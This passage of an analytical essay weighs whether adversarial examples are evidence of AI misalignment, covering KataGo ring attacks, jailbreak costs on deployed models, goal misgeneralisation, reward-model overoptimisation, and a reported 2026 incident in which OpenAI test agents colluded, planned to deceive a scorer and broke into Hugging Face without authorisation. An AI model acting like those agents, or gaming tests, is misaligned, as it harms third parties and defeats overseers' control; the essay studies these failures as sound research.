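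The attacker can spend more too. Let D be the computing power spent on adversarial training and A the computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

A = k · Dˢ, with s < 1

If s were one half, for example, a developer would have to use four times as much compute on training to double the compute an attacker needs. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker would gain. This was true at every model size that Howe and colleagues studied. But k increased with size, and if that continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. Some of the increase may reflect only the greater compute needed to run a larger model. This projection is still the best evidence for Christiano's side, though it is based on models of up to 12 billion parameters.

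A more important test for hidden failures is whether training against known attacks protects a model against others. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, all the training attacks added text at the end of the input. When the researchers moved the added text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost more of it. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection. Zimmerli and colleagues saw something similar after training an image classifier on pictures partly covered by masks. The classifier learned to handle masks of different shapes, but not masks in new colours. Larger models generalise further from known failures, but in these experiments only to attacks fairly close to those used in training.

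Reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training, show the same partial progress. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took pairs of answers that reward models ranked correctly and tried to make the worse answer score higher than the better one, using up to 512 rounds of edits. Simple edits, such as swapping or deleting words, succeeded 93 percent of the time against an ordinary reward model. After a combination of several kinds of adversarial training, they succeeded 63 percent of the time, and the average number of rounds rose from 98 to 276. Replacing words with others that fit the context still worked 97 percent of the time, down from 99, though the average number of rounds rose from 49 to 83.

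The hardened reward models were still more useful. When Tamber and colleagues used them to train chatbots, an AI judge preferred these chatbots to ones trained with the ordinary reward model, by 46 percent to 40 percent in one comparison, with the rest tied. The chatbots also drifted less from their starting point, which suggests that they were exploiting fewer of the reward model's errors. So adversarial training can reduce the practical harm from hidden failures even when a patient attacker can still exploit nearly every answer. Tamber and colleagues also warn that a smaller attack budget would have made their models look more robust than they were.

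### The Go programs

Go ought to be one of the easiest places to get rid of hidden failures. The best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs train to beat opponents. Go also avoids the dispute about how much an attacker may change a picture, because the rules determine who won.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 64 visits it is already superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see its parameters. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of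 the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a version using 4,096 visits.

The adversary won by steering KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring, not by playing good Go. This worked because KataGo badly misjudged how safe such a group was. Novices can easily learn to defend against the attack. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. The attack even worked against KataGo at ten million visits per move.

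KataGo's designers had not tried to make it robust, so this result did not show whether a defence would work. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games began from positions like those the adversary had created. The original adversary then won no games, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the defended program, it won 92 percent. This training took only 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence, and the new strategy was a slight variation on the old one. Another adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developer added examples of these attacks to the training. A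 further adversary still beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. Each new defender learned to win more than 95 percent of games against its training adversary. They then trained a new adversary from an early starting point, without training it against the intermediate defenders. It beat the final defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power.

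The third defence replaced the network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. Ring attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

The defences helped. Against the final defender at 65,536 visits, the strongest adversary won only 42 percent of games, and training it took 26 percent of the defender's computing power. But the attacks that kept working were mostly versions of one idea. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player, yet learning to handle one ring did not reliably prepare the program for the next. KataGo was already far stronger than the people who could spot its mistake, so more playing strength of the usual kind was not the remedy.

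### Letting the model think for longer

Adversaries beat KataGo less often when it searched more before each move. Language models can do something comparable by writing out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that longer reasoning reduced the success rate of many text attacks towards zero. Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that such images fooled an OpenAI model 46 percent of the time, and still did so 39 percent of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

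McDonald and colleagues think that reasoning helps only if the model perceives the input well enough to reason about it. They tested this on three models that accept both images and text, one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with extensive training. They told each model to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to make the model produce a particular sentence. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that sentence. After 100 steps of the attack, the loss for the model with the most adversarial training was 21.2 with the instruction and 13.5 without it. For the model with no adversarial training, the loss was 2.9 with the instruction and 6.4 without it, so the instruction seems to have helped the attacker, though the researchers ran each attack only twice.

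In one example, an altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout. A model with adversarial training mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and identified the insect. The same model without that training mentioned the snout four times, concluded that there wasn't one, and got the answer wrong. Extra reasoning time does little to help a model that is working from a false observation.

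### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky's forecast has held up so far. Companies are now openly trying to build general AI from machine learning, so the time he specified has arguably come. Image, Go and language models all still have squiggles, and finding them has not required a powerful intelligence. His further claim, that no possible amount of computing power would be enough, has not been tested.

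Christiano was partly right about the direction of the trend. Larger models learn more from each adversarial example, and their defences carry over somewhat better to new attacks. But his prediction was about altered photographs, and on those the best network still trails people by about 15 points, with slow progress since 2020. McDonald and colleagues infer from the scaling study behind that network that scaling up current methods alone is highly inefficient. Evidence from Go is also a problem for Christiano's view, although he could fairly reply that a program trained almost entirely by playing itself never had the right data.

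This is less favourable to Christiano than Davis's tentative 2024 verdict, which rested mainly on the experiment with human viewers. That experiment suggests that the remaining failures are becoming more like human ones, which is welcome, but it doesn't show that few remain. FAR.AI's more practical definition of "solved" depends on how hard it is to exploit a system that people actually use.

### The price of breaking a deployed model

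Developers have made some deployed language models much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, which is an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. The earlier system took them about ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. This roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort comes from only one pair of systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. Other topics were often much easier to attack, even on the same model.

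The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It also compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability, as measured by the test, accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute judges that resistance depends most on how much effort and money a company puts into developing, testing and deploying its safeguards.

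*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the areas tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

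All four were leading models of their time, so a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by capability. The $14,000 is also a lower bound. FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety", since it tried only a selection of known attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The price would seriously hinder a bored teenager, but not a well-funded criminal group.

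### Where the resistance comes from

A newer system may be harder to break because the model is larger, because its developer put more work into training it to refuse and fixing known weaknesses, or because separate filters check its inputs and outputs. Studies of deployed systems can't fully separate these causes, because companies change several things at once. But size is probably the least important. Howe and colleagues found that increasing size alone didn't reliably make models harder to break, and the UK AI Security Institute attributes the recent gains to safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

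More training doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an open 8-billion-parameter model after successive stages of training. The low-effort attack succeeded within ten attempts on half of the harmful requests after the first stage and on 90 percent after the last. They also compared a smaller model with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training cut the success rate of an attack written in ordinary language from 98 to 75 percent, but raised that of a gradient search from 36 to 67 percent. A developer who tested only the ordinary-language attack would have seen only the improvement.

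For misuse, the total effort an attack requires matters, regardless of where the resistance comes from. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers compare the effort needed to break a system with what an attacker would gain. A filter that turns a ten-minute job into a seven-hour one will deter many attackers and give the company more time to notice the rest, but it doesn't protect the public from attackers who can switch to a weaker model.

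A rising price of attack is weaker evidence about alignment. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and works one time in a million, so that a successful attack costs $10,000 on average. Most attackers would give up, but a system that failed by accident at the same rate would fail a thousand times in a billion daily uses. Ordinary users aren't searching for failures, so accidents should be far rarer, but nobody can work out from the price how much rarer.

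Filters weaken the inference further, because they can make attacks harder without changing the model. If a filter blocks dangerous biology, the model behind it may still generate that material as readily as before. A filter can also catch only the kinds of harm its designers had in mind. A company might spend a year making its model extremely hard to jailbreak for weapons advice and learn almost nothing about whether the same model would report a failed experiment as a success when nobody is attacking it.

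## Whether an error under attack shows a misaligned goal

If a model's resistance to attack reveals little about how it behaves when it isn't under attack, a successful attack may not reveal much either. A classifier that labels a panda a gibbon has made a mistake, but it has no goal that the mistake could serve. Premise 5 is that some hidden failures would be catastrophic and not mere errors. People who cite adversarial examples to support it usually have in mind a system that turns out to be pursuing the wrong goal.

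### Benign and malign failures

In 2018, Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it meets a situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically, or it may serve an outside attacker, as insecure software does. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

Christiano accepted that benign failures could threaten human survival in a sufficiently dangerous setting, as human incompetence can. But benign failures don't consistently work against human interests, whereas each malign failure favours whatever the system is pursuing. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He thought malign failures were less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. If he is right, alignment needs a much narrower guarantee than the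 one researchers have failed to achieve for image classifiers.

He also gave a reason to expect malign failures to come from a different source. Gradient descent makes a network intelligent only by improving what it does on the training data, so a malign failure, which requires intelligence, has to use parts of the network that also do something useful in training. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem faithfully, but perhaps only because they expect to die otherwise, and they would use the same intelligence to escape if they saw a chance. By contrast, an odd pattern of pixels typically triggers behavior in a classifier that training never shaped, so we should expect the resulting error to be senseless rather than planned.

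### Four cases

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign and a self-driving car misreads it as a speed limit sign. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that attackers can exploit classifiers through physical objects as well as image files. The car might drive into a busy junction and kill someone, but the failure would be benign in the sense that the software would still be directing the car to the address its passengers gave.

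A jailbroken chatbot is harder to classify because it is still competent. It may give fluent and accurate instructions for making a poison, which its developers certainly didn't intend. But the goal comes from the user, and Christiano counts serving an attacker as benign. Quintin Pope adds that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward inputs that would jailbreak it. A jailbreak would look much more like a malign failure if it left the model pursuing a goal of its own after the attacker had gone.

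A coding agent games its reward when it is supposed to repair a program and instead edits the tests so that the broken program passes. The edit takes skill and serves the wrong goal. The developers may be partly to blame for rewarding passed tests, but a goal can be unintended even when the reward encouraged it. The edit would be weaker evidence of a wrong goal if the agent had stumbled on it without understanding what the tests were for. The case for calling the failure malign is strongest when the agent can tell that its developers would object.

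The clearest case of a misaligned goal is a model that behaves well only while watched, since it has to detect whether anyone is watching and change its behavior accordingly. It can misbehave without an attacker, because going unwatched is a normal part of use. That condition is hard to create in a test, because testing a model is a way of watching it.

The misread sign and the jailbreak closely resemble the adversarial examples in the research literature, and both count as benign. The malign cases don't require a specially built input.

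### When a small error becomes a wrong goal

Christiano acknowledged that the line between incompetence and a misaligned goal is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the predicted preferences. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the full power of the search will go toward something the person doesn't want. The mistake was incompetence, but the result works against human interests as systematically as a bad goal would.

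A made-up example shows why the search matters. Suppose the predictions are right for nearly every plan, but one plan in a million is dreadful and gets the highest score. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of a hundred plans will get a dreadful one about once in 10,000 attempts, while a system that picks from ten million will almost always get one.

This is the most direct link between adversarial examples and misalignment. The flaw in the predictions is an ordinary adversarial example, and it becomes dangerous because another part of the system searches for high scores. Christiano hoped to keep the two kinds of failure separate by building systems that accept correction rather than try to behave optimally, though he called this hope highly speculative.

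### Pope's argument from imperfect humans

Pope argues that an aligned system doesn't have to withstand every attack. His argument has four steps:

1. For any human, however moral, there are inputs that would cause that person to act badly, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion.
2. The existence of such inputs does not make all humans misaligned.
3. Alignment therefore cannot require perfect robustness.
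4. What matters is whether a system steers towards or away from the inputs that break its values.

The first step is hard to deny, although Pope's examples differ from most adversarial examples. A starving person who steals food understands the situation and has a strong reason to steal, while there is no reason for a classifier to label a picture a gibbon. Exhaustion and the altered pictures that change what people see are closer matches.

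The second step depends on what "misaligned" means. If an aligned agent must act as intended in every possible situation, no human is aligned and the step is false. Some alignment researchers say something close to the claim that no human is aligned. Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to think human values lack adversarial examples. Dai adds that even well-meaning AI systems might trigger them by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. A remark quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem* suggests that human friendliness is largely a way of cooperating with others of similar power. If so, ordinary people's decency is a poor guide to how a much more powerful agent with human values would act.

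Still, most people would call a kind and honest person well-intentioned even if torture could make that person betray a friend. In this everyday sense of "well-intentioned", the second step is true and the third follows. Adversarial examples alone therefore don't show that a model is misaligned, although this argument doesn't show that any particular model is aligned.

The fourth step is a sensible but separate proposal about what to look for, and it doesn't follow from the other three. A gambler who knows that casinos are her weakness can be responsible with money if she stays out of them. Pope thinks that an AI system that knew it was vulnerable and wanted to avoid being manipulated would likewise take precautions. He considers such a system far easier to build than one that no input can fool. ChatGPT and GPT-4 already expressed weak preferences of this kind when asked about jailbreaks,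 though Pope granted that they could do nothing to make themselves more resistant. A model's stated preferences are also weak evidence of what it will do.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

We tolerate people who act badly under pressure partly because they usually have limited power and others can step in. An AI system in charge of a power grid might do far more damage before anyone could stop it, so a weakness that is acceptable in an employee might not be acceptable in that system. The system could be aligned and still be too fragile for the job.

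People also differ in ways that copies of a model do not. Suppose a trick has a one in ten chance of fooling each of 100 independent human guards. The chance that it would fool all of them is one in 10¹⁰⁰. With 100 copies of one model, given the same input, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Using different models may not solve the problem, because an attack developed against the Go program KataGo also worked on two others, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

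The most serious difficulty for Pope's fourth step is that a system can avoid a dangerous input only if it can recognise the danger. The gambler can avoid the casino because he can see it, but a classifier that is 97 percent confident in a wrong label has no indication that something is wrong. Precautions partly address this, since they don't always require recognising the individual threat. People lock their doors without knowing which passer-by is a burglar, and an AI system could refuse to act on text from unknown sources or ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. These precautions would probably stop many attacks, but not a misleading input from a source the system has good reason to trust.

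Steering away also helps only if the system's values are already good. A system with a bad goal might protect that goal just as carefully, and avoid inputs that would lead its developers to correct it. Pope's test therefore gives some evidence of how stable a system's values are, but we need other evidence to learn what they are.

FAR.AI partly agrees with Pope. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concedes that an aligned but exploitable main system would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and repair the weakness. The paper also names incompetence as one of the main reasons current systems are vulnerable, noting that KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting. FAR.AI is more worried about flaws in the models that supervise the main system. It also worries that even superintelligent systems might never become robust,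 and that they might then constantly exploit one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so that they don't attack. None of these dangers requires an exploited system to have had bad goals before the attack.

### Skilled agents that pursue the wrong object

Evidence about a system's goals has to come from watching what it does over many steps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learned to play simple video games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

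In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but during training, going right earned the same points as getting the coin.

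A simple score can hide this by looking like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 such levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line lay on the way. Another agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening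 the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory.

Does it make sense to attribute goals to such simple programs? Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to decide. Let τ be the sequence of moves an agent makes. They compared how probable τ would be if the agent were pursuing some goal R with how probable it would be if the agent were a mechanism d with no goal:

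p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the probability assigned to each goal or mechanism beforehand. If the agent scores badly but p_agent is larger than p_device on average, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably walked to where the target used to be had a probability above 99.9 percent of being goal-directed. One that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability below 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, but it shows that a single wrong label, such as a misclassified panda, contains almost no information about whether the system was pursuing any goal.

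Even a long sequence of moves may fit several goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Until that test, "go to the wall" and "go right" had both fit the actor's behaviour.

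Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to a classifier's reliance on unreliable features, because in both cases the system has learned a pattern that works in training and fails elsewhere. If the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found cause most adversarial examples, those examples are indirect evidence that training often produces a concept close to the intended one but not the same. In an agent, a goal that differs slightly from the intended one could be malign. This is probably the best argument that adversarial examples support premise 5, but the agent experiments show the same thing much more directly.

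Cases like the CoinRun agent are also more encouraging for testers. Someone only had to think of moving the coin to expose the agent's wrong goal, and no clever search was needed. When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Varied training can evidently fix a wrong goal when somebody has thought of the right thing to vary, but nobody has a complete list of what to vary for a general-purpose AI system.

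### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more consequential case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

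OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions ruled out other approaches, but roughly 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

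The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject calculated flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and they later gained access to private database records and code. About 700 agents took part, most of them apparently hoping to learn how the scorer worked. No such check existed, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

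Agents often recognised that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

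The agents showed restraint, but inconsistently. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent, the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

This looks malign by Christiano's definition, because the agents were highly competent and used that competence for something their instructions excluded. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from a harmful outcome, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He argues that intentions should be set before anyone looks at the results. OpenAI's instructions met that standard, and many agents' reasoning showed that they understood the instructions.

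No attacker had built an input to make the agents misbehave. The agent that started the main board was looking for a way to cheat before there were other agents to encourage it. The case is less clear for agents that arrived later, because they found a board full of requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This might make some of the later agents more like a jailbroken chatbot than a schemer, although the messages came from other copies of much the same system.

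The agents' goal is also difficult to identify. Wanting a passing score explains much of what they did, but some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysis was deceptive. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the 700 participants are closer to one example of a bad disposition than to 700 independent examples.

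The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report, from May 2026, that documented 44 other incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The companies involved were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. We can't turn this count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment.

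### How much adversarial examples contribute

Premise 5 doesn't strictly require a bad goal. Misreading a road sign can be catastrophic if a million cars make the same error, and a jailbroken model could help someone build a weapon. Adversarial examples are good evidence for such failures if the system controls something dangerous or can provide dangerous information. In those cases, carefully limiting what the system can do may protect people better than any change to its goals.

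Adversarial examples alone provide very little support for the claim that a system might competently pursue the wrong thing. They show that learned systems make bizarre mistakes and that attackers can misuse those systems, but they give hardly any reason to suspect that the systems have goals of their own. The CoinRun agent would still have run past the coin, and OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face, even if nobody had ever discovered adversarial examples.

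The evidence that does concern goals is also incomplete. The game-playing agents were harmless, and the attack on Hugging Face, though serious, was not a catastrophe. The attack also came to light during an evaluation, so it isn't an example of a system that passed every test and then revealed a bad goal in use. It makes premise 5 considerably more plausible for capable agents, but it doesn't show that tests would miss the failures we should fear most.

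## What would lead a deployed system to its hidden failures

A hidden failure does no harm until something triggers it. Premise 4 is that something in deployment will, but Quintin Pope gives a reason to doubt this. In computer security, a defence that blocks 99 percent of attacks soon loses its value, because attackers concentrate on the other 1 percent and share what works. Pope argues that training an AI to have good values is different because it involves no intelligent adversary. If a method produces a well-intentioned system 99 times in 100, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it, so the method will keep working.

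The obvious reply is that a misaligned system would itself become an adversary. It might look for gaps in its developers' tests and safeguards, including the rare cases in which a safeguard that works 99 percent of the time fails. Pope agrees that security thinking is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists. But he argues that the principles that determine whether training produces such a system are not adversaries, and he thinks alignment research should concentrate on that earlier step. He also thinks the field has made enormous progress there, mostly through large pretrained models. He cites a study in which more pretraining led the language model RoBERTa to learn the intended linguistic rule from a small set of examples instead of relying on superficial shortcuts in them.

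One critic accepted that training involves no intent to trick anyone, but pointed out that it still searches for a program that scores well on the data. Whether that program is an adversary depends mostly on the data and the scoring rule, and the critic thought most choices would miss the narrow target of an aligned system. Nobody has measured how narrow that target is, so this part of the disagreement remains open.

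Pope's distinction is less useful to someone who has to certify a finished system. A tester can't see whether the system came from one of the 99 good training runs or from the bad one. A system from the bad run may be able to work against the tests, so they may be least reliable on the systems they most need to catch. Premise 4 also doesn't require an intelligent adversary. The fast gradient sign method finds errors with one line of arithmetic, and any process that keeps pushing towards a system's errors can reach them, even if no one intends it to.

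### Hostile users and changed circumstances

People who want to misuse a model search for its failures. A jailbreak can cost from tens of dollars to more than ten thousand, but many people can share the work. If one in 100,000 of a service's billion users spent an hour a week looking for jailbreaks, they would spend 10,000 hours a week in total. For failures that somebody wants, such as instructions for making a weapon, premise 4 is very plausible unless the developer finds and fixes the weaknesses first.

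But these users look for failures they can use. Few have reason to search for an input that makes a model competently pursue a goal of its own, and they might not recognise one if they found it. Redwood's contractors were similarly biased towards the failures that most easily earned them credit. Hostile users therefore make premise 4 much more likely to hold for misuse than for malign failures.

Ordinary changes in circumstances can also expose a hidden failure, even when nobody is trying to cause one. The CoinRun agent's wrong goal became obvious as soon as someone moved the coin, and a general-purpose system will meet many more changes. Suppose the tests left out 100 kinds of situation, each with an independent 1 percent chance of arising in a given year. The chance that at least one arises that year is about 63 percent. A deployed system is therefore likely to meet situations its testers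 didn't cover. Most of these are probably harmless, and the calculation doesn't measure how badly the system would behave in them.

Pope and his critics have argued about this route using Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat when these were signs of good food, and people later invented ice cream. In Pope's account, people come to like ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits, so the lesson for developers is not to reward an AI for bad actions. A critic objected that a system might later find a bad action that wasn't available during training, just as ice cream wasn't available to our ancestors. The objection seems fair, because Pope explains how a system acquires a new habit while rewards are still shaping it, but a finished system may respond to something new because it resembles what training rewarded.

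Pope also concedes that avoiding rewards for bad actions isn't easy, partly because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

### Choosing the best answer by a flawed score

People can't grade millions of answers, so developers train a reward model to do it. People compare some pairs of answers, and the model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model.

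Developers check a reward model on answers like those it learned from, but training a system with it favours the answers it scores highest. These include good answers and also bad ones that the reward model overrates. A reward model that is right about nearly all ordinary answers can therefore still be wrong about most of the answers that training selects.

Suppose a chatbot writes n answers to a question and an evaluator picks the one with the highest score. The true quality of ordinary answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator scores these answers exactly right. But one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive invented citation. Its true quality is −5, but the evaluator gives it 10, so it beats any ordinary answer. The chance that at least one of the n answers contains an invented citation is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

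| Answers to choose from | Chance that an invented citation wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

Choosing from 100 answers works better than choosing from 10, but choosing from 1,000 works worse than taking the first answer. The score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. Checking the evaluator on 300 random answers would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 74 percent chance that none of them would contain an invented citation.

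Random noise in the evaluator's scores does less damage than such a blind spot. Suppose the evaluator has no blind spot, but its scores include random noise as large as the real differences in quality. The best-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8, so half the apparent gain comes from the noise. But choosing from 1,000 answers still raises the average quality, to 2.3. Selection becomes harmful when the evaluator makes rare but very large errors. Adversarial examples give some reason to expect such errors, because they show that a learned model with excellent accuracy on ordinary inputs can still be wrong with high confidence.

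### Overoptimisation in experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgement is expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, optimised a chatbot against one of these, and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

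To measure how far optimisation had moved the chatbot, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of the divergence between the chatbot's answers before and after, the true score when choosing the best of n answers was roughly

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score is highest at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With this method of selection, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the score were highest at 100 answers, it would take about five million answers to lose the whole gain. That is a much gentler decline than in the invented example, but reinforcement learning can move a chatbot much further from where it started. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, could withstand more optimisation.

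Researchers have since found partial remedies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models conservatively, for example by using the lowest of their scores. This practically eliminated the decline when choosing the best of n answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such combinations only reduced the problem, because the reward models sometimes shared errors. Adversarial training, which Tamber and colleagues tested on reward models, was another partial remedy.

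The analogy with adversarial examples is closest in reinforcement learning against a reward model. Szegedy's team held a classifier fixed and adjusted a picture to raise the score of a wrong label. Reinforcement learning holds a reward model fixed, at least for a while, and adjusts a chatbot to raise the score of its answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which works rather like the budget ε in an image attack. In both cases, a search moves towards inputs where a learned function's score no longer measures what it was trained to measure.

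With a reward model, however, the search happens before release, as a normal part of training. A failure it finds may show up in the chatbot's everyday answers, where testers have a good chance of seeing it. They will miss it if they grade the answers with the same reward model, or with another that makes the same mistakes. They may also miss it if the answers are too hard for people to judge, as with a long proof or a large body of code.

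### Which methods push a system against its evaluator

FAR.AI compared several approaches to alignment in 2023 by asking how easily a main AI system could exploit the helper model that trains or checks it, and how much incentive it would have to do so. These are its subjective ratings:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
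| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly amplifying an imitative model by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

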